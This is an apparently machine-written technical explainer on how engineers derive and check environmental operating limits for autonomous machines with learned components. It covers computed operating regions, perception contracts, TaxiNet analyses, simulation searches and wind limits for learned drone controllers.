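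The support vector machine may have scored poorly on the banana more because of its settings than because of the classifier itself. The researchers chose the settings with the largest average margin on the training data, whereas Schweidtmann and colleagues use this classifier because it can follow complicated shapes.

With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the kernel region's overlap with the two discs (the shared area divided by the area that either covers) was 0.855, against 0.488 for the hull. On the banana, the figures were 0.775 and 0.338. The hull did slightly better on the ring, 0.898 to 0.892, because the ring's hole is only a sixteenth of the full disc. But its errors lay on average 0.358 units from the true boundary, many of them inside the hole, while the kernel method's errors lay in a thin band, on average 0.144 units away.

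The kernel region performed worse with five variables. At the same threshold, it admitted 86 per cent of the points outside the true region because many small contributions added up. Setting the threshold from held-out records, which puts it very close to 1 in this case, corrects much of this error. In repeated tests on the slanted edge, the ring and the five-variable region, a 5 per cent budget for wrongful exclusions resulted in rates between 4.9 and 5.2 per cent. Across the budgets tested, the regions excluded at least 93.6 per cent of outside points.

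The bumps also line up with the axes, which matters for a constraint like the drone's, where the wind limit slopes with temperature. With 1,000 anchors, the overlap with the true region was 0.92 for a narrow band along one axis but 0.81 for a band at 45 degrees. The same file always yields the same region, but different samples of the same conditions may yield different regions. Regions from different random sets of 100 anchors overlapped by a little under 0.8 on average, and this rose to about 0.96 with 3,000 anchors.

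### The collision-avoidance case

The paper's aviation case contains no weather variables. It covers two simplified versions of a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft, one by climbing or descending and the other by turning. The vertical version's variables are the difference in altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate, the time to closest approach and the previous advice. Christensen and colleagues used 622,110 anchors for this version and 385,925 for the horizontal one, and a million test points for each.

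At every threshold, more than 99 per cent of the points in the computed regions were also in the known domains. But even at the most lenient threshold, the regions contained only 63 per cent of the points in the vertical domain and 66 per cent of those in the horizontal one. With a threshold set for a 10 per cent budget, these figures fell to 59 and 46 per cent. The budget applies to states distributed like the recorded ones, whereas many test points lay in parts of the domains with no recorded states.

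Both known domains are boxes without joint conditions, so a table of ranges would describe them perfectly. In a more informative test, the researchers declared one corner of the vertical domain forbidden, where the two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other in altitude and within 8 seconds of their closest approach. The convex hull of the remaining records admitted 54.7 per cent of the test points in that corner. The kernel method admitted 4.2 per cent, and 0.55 per cent after it was corrected using records from the corner as known bad points. One experiment of this kind used 62,192 bad points, which is far more failures than any drone operator would want to record, and the correction guarantees nothing away from the recorded failures.

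### Recorded weather and safe weather

Christensen and colleagues state the main limitation: the region reflects where data are dense, not which conditions are safe, so dangerous conditions in the log stay inside it unless someone labels them. An anchor's affinity at its own position is always 1. So if the invented drone landed successfully just once in a 14 m/s wind, the region includes that wind at any threshold, unless a failure was recorded at exactly the same point. But one success rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

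The researchers reply that proving safety inside the region is a separate task, and that the region should be one piece of evidence in a larger safety case. This is fair, but it means that operating inside the region does not guarantee any level of performance. Engineers could link the region to performance by labelling a record acceptable only if the detector located the landing pad to within 30 centimetres. The result would then depend heavily on the labels, and the researchers have not tested the effect of wrong labels or of conditions that change between development and service.

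The region cannot limit a variable that nobody recorded. A region computed only from temperature and wind can admit freezing drizzle, just as the drone's written constraint did, and more dry flights near freezing only raise the affinity. Recording more variables helps, but it spreads the data thinly. With five bands per variable, two variables give 25 cells, and 1,000 flights average 40 per cell. Five variables give 3,125 cells, so the same flights average about one for every three cells.

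The computed region tends to leave out rare but acceptable weather, because sparsely recorded conditions score lowest. In the invented town from the earlier example, cold and windy hours make up 4 per cent of the year. A region allowed to leave out 5 per cent of hours could exclude all of them. The log also reflects past decisions. If dispatchers kept the drone on the ground below −5 °C, the log has no records from colder days, and the computed region reproduces their limit, making it look as if the data had confirmed it.

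The researchers regard excluding unvisited conditions as cautious, and expect the computed region to improve as records accumulate. They prove that it converges on the true region if the anchors are spread evenly over the true region, but the records in a weather log are never spread evenly. A drone confined to its computed region also can't collect the missing records in ordinary service, so someone has to authorise test flights outside it.

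### Expert limits and computed limits

Limits set by experts also have weaknesses. *Setting AI in context* (2022), an interview study at a car-industry supplier, found no common standard for describing operating conditions, unclear procedures for deriving them, undocumented assumptions, and little involvement from the developers of individual functions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), also from the German Aerospace Center, notes that EASA's approach depends on defined operational domains but gives developers no further guidance on defining them.

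Experts can still set limits without recorded data. They can forbid flight in freezing drizzle before anyone has tried it, and they can calculate the wind speed at which the motors run out of thrust. A dispatcher can check a forecast against a limit of 10 m/s at a glance, but needs software to check it against a computed region made of a thousand overlapping bumps. A computed region is better at capturing links between variables that nobody thought to state, and anyone with the same records and settings can reproduce it. Christensen and colleagues recommend using it to support experts, especially where expertise is scarce, and want experts to exclude dangerous conditions that the records don't cover.

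The points where the computed region and the written constraint disagree are worth examining. The drone's written constraint allows a wind of 8 m/s at −5 °C. If the computed region excludes that point, the engineers probably have too few flights near it and can schedule some. If the region includes 11 m/s on a mild day, above the written limit of 10 m/s, then either the limit is too strict or the drone was lucky to fly safely beyond it. The engineers should look at those flights before they change the limit.

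Both approaches describe the surroundings in variables that people chose. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that relying on such a description creates false confidence, because a neural network works on arrays of numbers and does not necessarily fail in the fog or rain that people find difficult. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) likewise separates the stated domain from the region that a model has learned. In its example, a detector tuned for the best overall score still fails to learn a particular traffic sign. Developers cannot find this kind of gap in a log of temperatures and winds, because the log records the conditions but not the network's outputs. Ryan and McDermid propose probing the trained network to find out where it works, although they are unsure how feasible that is.

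## Finding the conditions in which learned perception is safe

Ryan and McDermid propose testing a trained perception network with a simulator. Engineers render the same scene in many kinds of weather and light, run the network on each image, and compare its estimates with the true state to map how its error varies with conditions. To derive an environmental constraint from this map, they also need to know how the controller responds to the error and how the machine then moves, because the size of the error alone does not determine whether the machine ends up somewhere unsafe.

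### From component error to system safety

Suppose that the invented delivery drone, in a simplified descent, moves sideways at each step by a fifth of the distance its landing-pad detector reports. If $x$ is the true sideways distance from the pad's centre and $d$ is the detector's error, then

$$x_{\text{next}} = x - 0.2\,(x + d) = 0.8\,x - 0.2\,d.$$

If glare shifts every estimate 50 centimetres in the same direction, the drone settles 50 centimetres from the centre of the pad. If the 50-centimetre error instead alternates between left and right at each step, the drone sways less than 6 centimetres either way. The detector is equally inaccurate in both cases, but on a pad 60 centimetres wide, only the swaying drone lands on target. Timing also matters, because the drone can correct a bad estimate made at a height of 20 metres but not one made in the last half-second before landing.

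Some estimates can be wrong every time without causing harm. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading from a camera image, and a simple controller uses these estimates to steer. In the paper's model, an aircraft that starts on the centreline stays there even if the network estimates at every step that it is to the left and pointing right, because the controller responds by going straight, which happens to be correct. On a real taxiway, the first bump would turn the aircraft, and the wrong estimates would then matter.

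Engineers can also work backwards, from a requirement on the whole system to a requirement on one component. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, do this for a driving system and for a Boeing system that warns pilots of vehicles on the runway. Let $z$ be the type of situation, $l$ a description of the component's error and of the uncertainty it reports, and $\alpha$ the permitted rate of failure. The requirement is then

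$$\sum_z P(z) \sum_l P(l \mid z)\, P(\text{failure} \mid l, z) < \alpha.$$

The last factor is estimated by running the rest of the system on recorded data with different errors and uncertainties. The inequality then limits how often the component may make each kind of error.

Suppose the drone's landings fail 0.1 per cent of the time when the detector's error is below 30 centimetres and 20 per cent of the time when the error is larger, and the operator accepts a failure rate of 1 per cent overall. Large errors may then occur on at most 4.5 per cent of landings. If a steadier controller fails on only 5 per cent of landings with large errors, the limit rises to 18 per cent. If large errors occur on 10 per cent of landings in mist, the constraint excludes mist with the original controller but allows it with the steadier one, although the detector is the same.

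### Perception contracts

A limit on the failure rate still allows some failures. Perception contracts support the stronger claim that the machine never reaches an unsafe state. A perception contract is a function $M$ that assigns to each true state $x$ a set $M(x)$ of permitted estimates. Let $C$ be a set of environmental conditions and $R$ the set of states in which the machine must stay. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) requires two things of $M$.

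The first is conformance. For every relevant state $x$ and every condition $e$ in $C$, the component's estimate must lie in the permitted set:

$$h(S(x, e)) \in M(x).$$

The other condition is correctness, which requires the machine to stay in $R$ from every permitted starting state, whichever value in $M(x)$ the estimate takes at each step. Permitting more estimates makes conformance easier but correctness harder. A contract that permits every estimate has perfect conformance, but no controller could be safe under it. Safety is easy to prove if the contract permits only the exact truth, but no real detector conforms to such a contract.

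Together, the two conditions imply that the real machine is safe in $C$. Engineers calculate all the states the machine could reach if its estimates took any values the contract permits. The real machine starts in one of these states. While it is in one of them, conformance ensures that its next estimate satisfies the contract, so its next state is also one of them. By correctness, all of these states lie in $R$.

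Conformance has to hold in every state the machine reaches, but nobody knows those states before the proof, so the reasoning seems circular. Li and colleagues avoid this by first guessing a large set of states, such as a broad corridor around the whole approach. If the contract holds throughout the corridor, they can prove that the machine stays in a much narrower part of it.

### Shrinking the conditions until the proof succeeds

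The engineers do not know in advance which conditions $C$ allow such a contract. Li and colleagues' algorithm, DaRePC, finds them by trial. It begins with a wide range of conditions and one nominal condition, such as clear midday light, in which the system is safe for at least one starting state. It then proceeds as follows.

1. Sample many pairs of states and conditions, run the perception component on each, and record its estimates.
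2. Fit the contract. One regression predicts the typical estimate for each true state, which becomes the centre of $M(x)$. Another sets the radius, so that a chosen share of the recorded estimates falls inside.
3. Calculate the states the machine could reach under this contract from the permitted starting states.
4. If all of them stay in $R$, accept those starting states as safe. If at some moment all of them lie outside $R$, stop and return a counterexample. If only some lie outside, split the starting states into smaller groups, drop the conditions in which the estimates were far from the truth, and fit a new contract.

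Splitting the starting states into smaller groups helps because the calculation overestimates how widely the possible paths spread. It has to cover every path from every starting state in a group at once, and paths from a smaller group spread out less. Dropping bad conditions shrinks the radius of the contract, which narrows the spread further.

Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm finishes if the contract shrinks toward the component's actual output as the conditions approach the nominal one, and if the system does not run exactly along the edge of $R$. They checked the contract's narrowing on 80,000 stored samples and found that each contract lay inside the previous one. The guarantee is modest, though, because the algorithm might finish with a region barely larger than the nominal condition.

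The number of samples comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far a measured share can stray from the true one. If $\hat{p}$ is the measured conformance over $n$ samples and $p$ the true conformance, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

$$p \geq \hat{p} - \sqrt{\frac{-\ln \delta}{2n}}.$$

To keep the gap down to $\varepsilon$, engineers need

$$n = \frac{-\ln \delta}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

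With $\delta = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is $6.908 / 0.0002$, or about 34,500 samples. Halving $\varepsilon$ to 0.005 quadruples the number of samples, while reducing $\delta$ tenfold increases it by only a third.

The formula does not remove the need for the enormous test programmes calculated earlier for the drone, even though it does not contain the number of environmental variables. It concerns average conformance, which can be good even if every estimate in a small range of glare conditions falls outside the contract.

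Strictly, Hoeffding's inequality also requires engineers to fix the contract before they draw the samples. The published algorithm uses the same samples to build the contract and to measure conformance to it, which tends to overstate conformance. With tens of thousands of samples and a simple regression, the effect is probably small.

### Landing an aircraft and flying through gates

Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated machines. In the landing study, an aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from a runway and descends towards it on a 3-degree slope. A neural network marks known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation derives the aircraft's position from them. The aircraft must stay inside a series of rectangles that shrink towards the touchdown point. In the drone study, a quadcopter flies through a sequence of gates in a photorealistic copy of the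 researchers' laboratory. It locates itself with a particle filter, a program that keeps many guesses about the drone's position and discards those that do not match the camera images.

| | Landing aircraft | Drone course |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions at the start | ambient light 0.2 to 1.2, sun angle −0.1 to 0.6 radians | fog 0 (clear) to 1 (heavy), ambient light −1 (dark) to 0 (bright) |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
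| Conformance required | 90% | 70% |
| Conformance on the sampled data | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance along simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe flights inside the final region | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights outside it | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

For the drone, the final region is a rounded patch around clear, bright conditions. The landing region is more irregular. Much of what the algorithm removed has ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15, as one might expect. But it also removed a pocket where the ambient light is close to ideal, between 0.95 and 1.1, and the sun angle is between 0.25 and 0.4 radians (14 to 23 degrees). There, the sun's glare makes the runway too bright for the network to find its points. At the same sun angles but with ambient light of only 0.4 to 0.6, perception was reliable because the sun made up for the dim surroundings.

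Neither a table of ranges nor a single convex polytope can express this region. Testers who assumed that landing gets harder as the light gets dimmer would have missed the problem with glare. A dispatcher would also need the light limits converted to lux, because they are written as simulator settings.

The safe conditions also depend on where the aircraft starts its approach. The table's landing results apply to aircraft that start between 118 and 122 metres above the ground. When the researchers widened this to 100 to 140 metres and tripled the range of starting distances, the algorithm returned a counterexample. All 30 flights simulated from the starting states and conditions it identified violated the requirement. A constraint on light and sun would therefore also need to limit the approach.

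Two of the ten landings outside the region succeeded, so the region leaves out some conditions in which the aircraft can land. The successes inside it are limited evidence of safety, so most of the case for safety has to come from the proof. Thirty successes in 30 flights show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that fewer than about 9.5 per cent of flights fail, and for 20 successes in 20 flights the limit is about 14 per cent. The simulated aircraft also flies in still air at 10 m/s, slower than an ordinary aeroplane can fly, so it has more time to recover from a bad estimate than a real one would.

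### How much the proof covers

The proof assumes that every estimate lies inside the contract, but neither contract contained them all. Along the 30 simulated landings, about 410 of some 30,000 estimates fell outside, an average of 14 per flight. The proof no longer applies to a flight once this happens. All 30 flights still met the requirement, and only one strayed from the calculated states, probably because the aircraft moves very little between estimates, so a single bad one does little damage. A run of bad estimates in the same direction could do a lot of damage, as in the drone's descent above, and conformance does not distinguish such a run from isolated errors.

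The drone study departs much further from the proof's assumptions. Li and colleagues required only 70 per cent conformance because this perception system was so sensitive, and more than a quarter of the sampled estimates fell outside the contract. The definition of a contract also treats the estimate as a function of the current state and conditions, whereas a particle filter also uses past images. The researchers handled this by sampling along the drone's planned path. The algorithm clearly found good conditions for the drone, since 20 flights succeeded inside the region and 19 of 20 failed outside it. But this evidence comes from simulated flights, and the proof adds little to it.

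Conformance also depends on where the samples come from. Both contracts scored higher along simulated flights than on the samples they were built from, and a different mix of conditions could also lower the score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their result makes sense only if the sampling distribution stays the same in service. An airport where most approaches meet a low sun would break that assumption even if every flight stayed within the permitted region. *Measurement-robust* control, an earlier method for learned perception, has a similar weakness because it assumes a fixed bound on the error. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) proposes a controller that adapts when measurements fall outside the training distribution.

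### Acting on the riskiest possible state

A contract gives the permitted estimates for each true state, but a machine in operation has only the estimate. It can use the contract in reverse. For an estimate $y$, the set of true states that could have produced it is

$$M^{-1}(y) = \{x : y \in M(x)\}.$$

Suppose a car's camera measures 40 metres to the vehicle ahead, but in fog the true distance for that reading could be anywhere from 25 to 45 metres. The car can brake as if the distance were 25 metres.

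*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) tested a reversed contract on a real quadcopter, which had to switch off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres wide on a landing pad. The quadcopter landed safely with the contract but not without it, and on test data the true position lay outside the predicted set less than 0.2 per cent of the time. The quadcopter flew indoors, so the experiment did not test the effects of weather, and it located the pad by a printed marker. Most of its error arose because the camera and the motion-tracking system were not synchronised.

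*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) examines the effect of weather on a simulated car that follows another along a lane. The car used one neural network to find the vehicle ahead and another to find the lane markings. It was tested in 54 scenarios, which combined three roads, three steering controllers and six kinds of weather, from heavy fog and rain to clear skies. When given the true distances instead of the networks' estimates, the car was safe in all 54. With the estimates, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios, and in the other 45 it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane.

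The researchers then trained another network to predict the set of possible true states from each estimate, and had the controller act on the riskiest state in the set. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe (73 per cent), and the car took 2.8 per cent longer to finish on average. In the remaining 12, the predicted set did not always contain the true state. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time.

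The steering controller had a large effect. Of the 12 remaining failures, nine involved Pure Pursuit and three involved Stanley. None involved the third controller, a simplified geometric rule, although all three were tested in the same weather and on the same roads with the same networks. With the geometric rule, the correction made the car safe in all six kinds of weather tested, rather than only in clear skies. Heavier fog and rain did not always bring more failures. There was one failure at the second-heaviest level and four at the third-heaviest.

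The proof requires full conformance, and it also requires that any command that is safe in a riskier state is safe in a less risky one. The second condition is reasonable for the distance to the vehicle ahead, because braking for a near car also protects against a far one, but it is doubtful for steering. If the car might be either near the left edge of its lane or slightly right of the centre, a sharp right turn would correct the first position, which is riskier, but could take the car out of the lane from the second.

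*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) avoids this difficulty by predicting a set of states that contains the true state with a probability the user chooses, and permitting an action only if it is safe for every state in the set. The guarantee is again statistical, and in dense fog the set may be so wide that no action is permitted.

### Requirements derived without the network

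Păsăreanu and colleagues leave the perception component out of the calculation and let its estimates take any value. They describe TaxiNet's controller and the aircraft's motion as a finite set of states with steps between them. A program then works backwards from the forbidden states, in which the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the centreline or has turned more than 35 degrees, and marks every estimate that would lead to one of them. The remaining sequences of estimates form the weakest assumption, which is the least demanding requirement that still keeps the aircraft safe.

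The requirement can allow some estimates that an accuracy score would count as wrong. With three positions and three headings, there are nine possible estimates. If the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and pointing right, three of the nine are acceptable because the controller turns left in response to any of them: the correct estimate and the two that misjudge either the position or the heading by one step. Counting those two errors as failures would make the environmental constraint stricter than safety requires.

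The resulting assumption was also much smaller than the model used to calculate it. The model of controller and motion had 99 states, and the assumption, when stated in terms of estimates alone, had 7. With 101 positions instead of three, the model had 92,709 states, the assumption had 301, and the program took 82 seconds.

The requirement applies to any network, so it stays valid when engineers retrain the network. A perception contract describes one network, and engineers would have to fit it again after retraining. But the weakest assumption does not include weather conditions, so engineers still have to run the network in fog, rain and low sun to find out where it meets the requirement. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove this formally. The method also depends on a coarse model of the aircraft, with three headings and no wind disturbance.

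### Searching simulated weather for failures

In a simulation search, engineers run the whole system under many conditions and look at the failures. This requires neither a contract nor a finite model. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to a version of TaxiNet that followed a runway's centreline, using a toolkit called VerifAI and a flight simulator. The tests varied the time of day from 6 am to 6 pm, the cloud, the rain, and the aircraft's starting position and angle. The aircraft started up to 8 metres off the centreline and had to come within 1.5 metres of it in 10 seconds, then stay there for the rest of a 30-second run.

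The aircraft met this requirement in 55.2 per cent of about 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent. When the researchers repeated the failed runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates, none failed, so the network's errors had caused every failure.

The network did badly in the dim light of early morning and near 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses it and hides the markings. Those causes were easy to guess. But it also did badly from 2 to 3 pm under a clear sky, when the picture was bright and sharp. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon problem went away. Cloud helped at 2 pm by removing the shadow, but dark cloud made things much worse at 8 am. Because the effect of cloud depends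 on the time of day, separate limits on each would not capture it.

Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network on images from the full range of simulated conditions. Success rose to 82 per cent and no longer depended on cloud or time of day. A rule against taxiing on clear afternoons would therefore have made sense only for the old network. Training on a new set of the same size, with more images of the runway crossing, raised success to 86 per cent, although the aircraft still typically strayed several metres there. When the researchers instead added crossing images to the existing set and trained further, success fell to 73 per cent. They note that a 14 per cent failure rate is far too high for a safety-critical system and that TaxiNet was only a prototype.

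Random runs spend much of their time on conditions that cause no trouble, so engineers often steer the search. They can steer it towards failure, as VerifAI did. After about 1,200 runs, it had concentrated 79 per cent of its samples on the stretch of runway around the crossing. This is efficient for studying one weakness but may overlook others. Langford (2022) steers towards variety instead in his Michigan State University dissertation, *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. His program, Enki, generates conditions such as a raindrop on the lens and keeps those whose effects on the network differ most from those already found.

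Langford tried this on a network that classifies small photographs with 91 per cent accuracy. A raindrop could leave the answer unchanged or make it wrong, depending on the drop's size and position. Enki settled on large drops near the centre of the image, which produced the widest range of behaviour. Its conditions caused more wrong answers than randomly chosen conditions did. These tests check only the network's output, so engineers would still have to find out which wrong answers endanger the machine.

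A search can show that a condition is unsafe, but a lack of failures does not prove that a region is safe. A search can also cover more variables than the two in each of Li and colleagues' studies, so it can help engineers decide which variables a contract needs. That choice matters because Fremont and colleagues would have missed the shadow if they had varied the cloud and rain but run every test at noon.

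## Finding how much wind a learned controller can withstand

To find a learned controller's wind limit, engineers need to know how much of the wind's force the learned component cancels and how far the remaining force can push the machine.

### The push that remains

The invented delivery drone shows the calculation in its simplest form. Let $e(k)$ be the drone's sideways distance from its path at step $k$, in metres. (Elsewhere $e$ stands for the environmental conditions.) Suppose that

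$$e(k+1) = 0.8\,e(k) + d(k).$$

As in the descent example, feedback removes a fifth of the distance at each step, but here $d(k)$ is the disturbance from the wind. The learned compensator predicts the wind's push $f(k)$ and commands the opposite of its prediction $\hat f(k)$, so

$$d(k) = f(k) - \hat f(k).$$

A perfect prediction leaves no disturbance, and a prediction of zero leaves all of the disturbance from the wind. A bad enough prediction leaves a larger disturbance than the wind alone would have caused.

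Nobody can list the wind's future pushes, but engineers can bound them. Because wind force grows with the square of the wind speed $w$, they might assume that

$$|d(k)| \leq c\,w^2,$$

where the constant $c$ includes an allowance for gusts. The pushes between $-cw^2$ and $cw^2$ form a bounded disturbance set. It contains every push that the design must tolerate, with no claim about which ones are likely.

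The engineers then look for an invariant set, which is a set of positions that the drone cannot leave as long as every push belongs to the disturbance set. Suppose the drone is at most $r$ metres from its path. One step later, it is at most $0.8r + cw^2$ metres away. If this is no more than $r$, which requires $r \geq 5cw^2$, the drone is still within $r$ metres, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. The drone has a corridor of 1 metre on either side of its path, so the corridor is invariant if

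$$5cw^2 \leq 1.$$

With the plain controller, which uses no learning, $c$ is 0.002 and the wind limit is 10 m/s, the same as in the drone's written constraint for mild days. The earlier calculation for the backup controller gave 11.4 m/s, but it ignored gusts, and gusts 14 per cent above the mean would account for the difference. A constant 12 m/s wind pushes the drone 0.288 metres at every step. The drone is 0.97 metres from its path after five steps and outside the corridor after six.

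### Different limits for the same drone

The limit changes with the quality of the learned component's predictions.

| Case | $c$ | Wind limit | Largest distance from the path at 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.002 | 10 m/s | 0.81 m |
| Learning halves the remaining push | 0.001 | 14.1 m/s | 0.41 m |
| Learning extrapolates wrongly | 0.003 | 8.2 m/s | 1.22 m |

In the last case, the compensator increases the size of the push by half. This would happen if it pushed with the wind at half the wind's force, or against the wind at two and a half times that force.

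The compensator's training flights covered wind only up to 8 m/s, so they don't show which value of $c$ applies in stronger wind. The true behaviour may also follow neither curve. For example, if the compensator cancels half the push up to 8 m/s and its correction then stays constant, the remaining push above 8 m/s is $0.002w^2 - 0.064$ and the wind limit is 11.5 m/s.

Without evidence from stronger winds, the engineers should use the compensator only up to 8 m/s, and only if tests confirm its performance there. They should use the plain controller from 8 to 10 m/s and keep the drone on the ground above 10 m/s. Both limits need a margin for errors in measuring the wind, and the lower limits for cold weather still apply. Because the whole corridor is invariant under the plain controller up to 10 m/s, the drone can switch controllers anywhere inside it, as long as the switch causes no jolt.

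To justify a higher limit, the engineers can calculate the remaining push from test flights, since $d(k) = e(k+1) - 0.8\,e(k)$. If the drone's distance grows from 0.30 to 0.36 metres in one step, the push was 0.12 metres. At 10 m/s this gives $c = 0.0012$, which lowers the hoped-for limit from 14.1 to 12.9 m/s. A longer flight may contain a larger push than any in the log, so the largest logged push is not a strict bound.

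Test flights in wind above 10 m/s also need more room. At 14.1 m/s, the plain controller can drift 2 metres from the path, so it can serve as a backup in an open field but not in the 1-metre corridor. If an operator raised the limit to 14.1 m/s in service and the compensator failed, no backup could keep the drone in its corridor.

### Flights beyond the training wind

Researchers have tested learned controllers in winds stronger than those in their training data. In a much-cited early example, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues flew one at the California Institute of Technology (*Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, 2022). Two works from 2026 made similar tests in simulation. *Physics-infused Learning for Aerial Manipulator in Winds and Near-Wall Environments* (Zhang and Geng) compares Neural-Fly's learning method with a hybrid of physics and learning. *Wind-Aware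 Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (Al Tasim and Sun) adds learned corrections to a plain feedback controller.

| Work | Setting | Training wind | Test wind | Error with learning | Error without learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Connell and colleagues | Real drone in a wind tunnel | 0 to 6.1 m/s | 12.1 m/s | 8.7 cm | 21.6 cm |
| Zhang and Geng, Neural-Fly's method | Simulation | Headwind up to 3 m/s, vertical wind up to 5 m/s | 12 m/s horizontally and vertically | 48 cm horizontally, 31 cm vertically | 5.8 m horizontally, 11.1 m vertically |
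| Zhang and Geng, hybrid | Same simulation | Same | Same | 20 cm horizontally, 6 cm vertically | Same |
| Al Tasim and Sun | Simulation | 3 to 12 m/s | 13 to 15 m/s | 1.30 m | 5.19 m |

The errors can't be compared across studies because the drones flew different courses and the researchers used different averages. Within each study, learning helped even in winds beyond those used in training.

Neural-Fly trains a neural network $\phi$ before flight to turn the drone's motion into a set of force patterns. A short list of weights $a$ combines these patterns into an estimate of the wind force, $\phi a$. In flight, the controller updates only the weights, 50 times a second, using both the error in its force estimate and the drone's distance from its path.

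The drone tilts more in stronger wind, so the network could have learned to recognise each training wind by its typical tilt. O'Connell and colleagues therefore trained a second network to guess the wind from the force patterns, and trained the first network to make these guesses fail. This forced information about the wind into the weights, which the controller can adjust to a new wind. The training used only 12 minutes of flight, two minutes in each of six constant winds.

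In the tests, the drone flew a figure of eight 2.5 metres wide. Its mean error was 2.9 centimetres in still air, 3.7 in a 4.2 m/s wind and 8.7 in a 12.1 m/s wind. Between those two wind speeds, the square of the speed grew 8.3-fold but the error grew only 2.4-fold, probably because the adaptation cancelled most of the steady force. The simple $cw^2$ bound would therefore exaggerate how quickly such a controller's error grows with wind speed.

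The learned patterns helped less in the strongest constant wind. O'Connell and colleagues compared Neural-Fly with a controller that has no learned model and estimates the wind force from measured acceleration. Neural-Fly's error was 54 per cent lower in still air, 35 per cent lower at 8.5 m/s and only 14 per cent lower at 12.1 m/s. They could not find the wind speed at which Neural-Fly fails because the tunnel's maximum was 12.1 m/s. Outdoors, they flew it in wind of up to about 4.9 m/s, with a mean error of 7.5 centimetres.

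They also proved that the drone's distance from its path eventually stays within

$$\sup_t \Bigl[\, C_1 \lVert d(t)\rVert + C_2 \lVert \epsilon(t)\rVert + C_3 \bigl(\lambda \lVert a(t)\rVert + \lVert \dot a(t)\rVert\bigr) \Bigr].$$

Here $d$ is the part of the wind force that the learned patterns cannot represent even with the best weights, $\epsilon$ is measurement noise, $\dot a$ is how fast the best weights change, and $\lambda$ is a setting that pulls the weights towards zero. $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are constants. This generalizes the drone's $5cw^2$ calculation, but it does not give a wind limit by itself, because nobody knows how large $d$ is in an untested wind. The equations also assume that the motors deliver whatever force the controller commands.

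### Doubts about the simulated successors

Zhang and Geng's comparison probably favours their hybrid. The hybrid calculates the force on each propeller from the physics of its blades and uses a neural network only for the rest. The simulator calculates the true forces with a finer version of the same physics, so the hybrid starts with nearly the right formula. The hybrid also receives the local wind velocity as an input, and Zhang and Geng do not address how to estimate it. The result still supports the idea that a physical formula extrapolates better than learned patterns, if the formula is right.

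The paper is also inconsistent about its training range. It states that the tests at 4, 8 and 12 m/s all exceed the training winds, then places 4 and 8 m/s within the range encountered in training. The training table lists headwinds of at most 3 m/s, so all three tests exceeded the horizontal training range. At 4 and 8 m/s, Neural-Fly's method and the hybrid performed about equally well.

In Al Tasim and Sun's test, the learned controller's error roughly doubled beyond its training range, from 0.68 to 1.30 metres. Its worst flight had an error of 3.8 metres, compared with 47 metres for the plain controller. The plain controller is a weak baseline because it lacks an integral term, which usually removes steady error. Al Tasim and Sun describe the result as evidence "of graceful degradation, not of extrapolated mastery".

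The test winds may also have been closer to the training winds than the stated speeds indicate. Those speeds apply 10 metres above the ground, but the drone flew much higher. In one of the paper's examples, a stated wind of 6 m/s was about 9.6 m/s at the drone. At that ratio, the strongest training wind of 12 m/s would be about 19 m/s at the drone. The simulator capped the mean wind at 20 m/s, so the test winds from 13 to 15 m/s would all have reached the cap.

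*Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a learned controller handled winds of up to 10 m/s, five times the strongest wind in its training. But the training winds reached only 2 m/s, and the drone followed its course at only 2 m/s. The ratio between training and test winds is therefore a poor guide to a wind limit, which depends more on the drone's spare thrust.

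### When the measured push exceeds the bound

A calculation based on a bounded disturbance set is only as reliable as the bound. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes the difficulty of choosing it. A wide bound shrinks the region in which the machine is provably safe and restricts what it may do there, but if the bound is narrower than the real disturbance, the proof fails.

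Their framework models the disturbance as an opponent that always makes the worst push the bound allows. The calculation yields a safe region and a control action that keeps the machine inside it. A learning program can choose any control action in the interior of the region, but the safe action takes over at the edge. The bound can vary by location, and the program revises it from measurements during flight.

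Fisac and colleagues also calculate how long a bound will remain valid. If the present disturbance lies a distance $m$ inside the bound, the bound holds for at least

$$\Delta t = \frac{m}{(L_d + L_D)\,C},$$

where $L_d$ and $L_D$ limit how sharply the disturbance and its bound change as the machine's state changes, and $C$ is the fastest rate at which the state can change. With invented figures, a margin of 0.5 newtons, a combined change of at most 1 newton per metre and a speed of 2 m/s give a quarter of a second.

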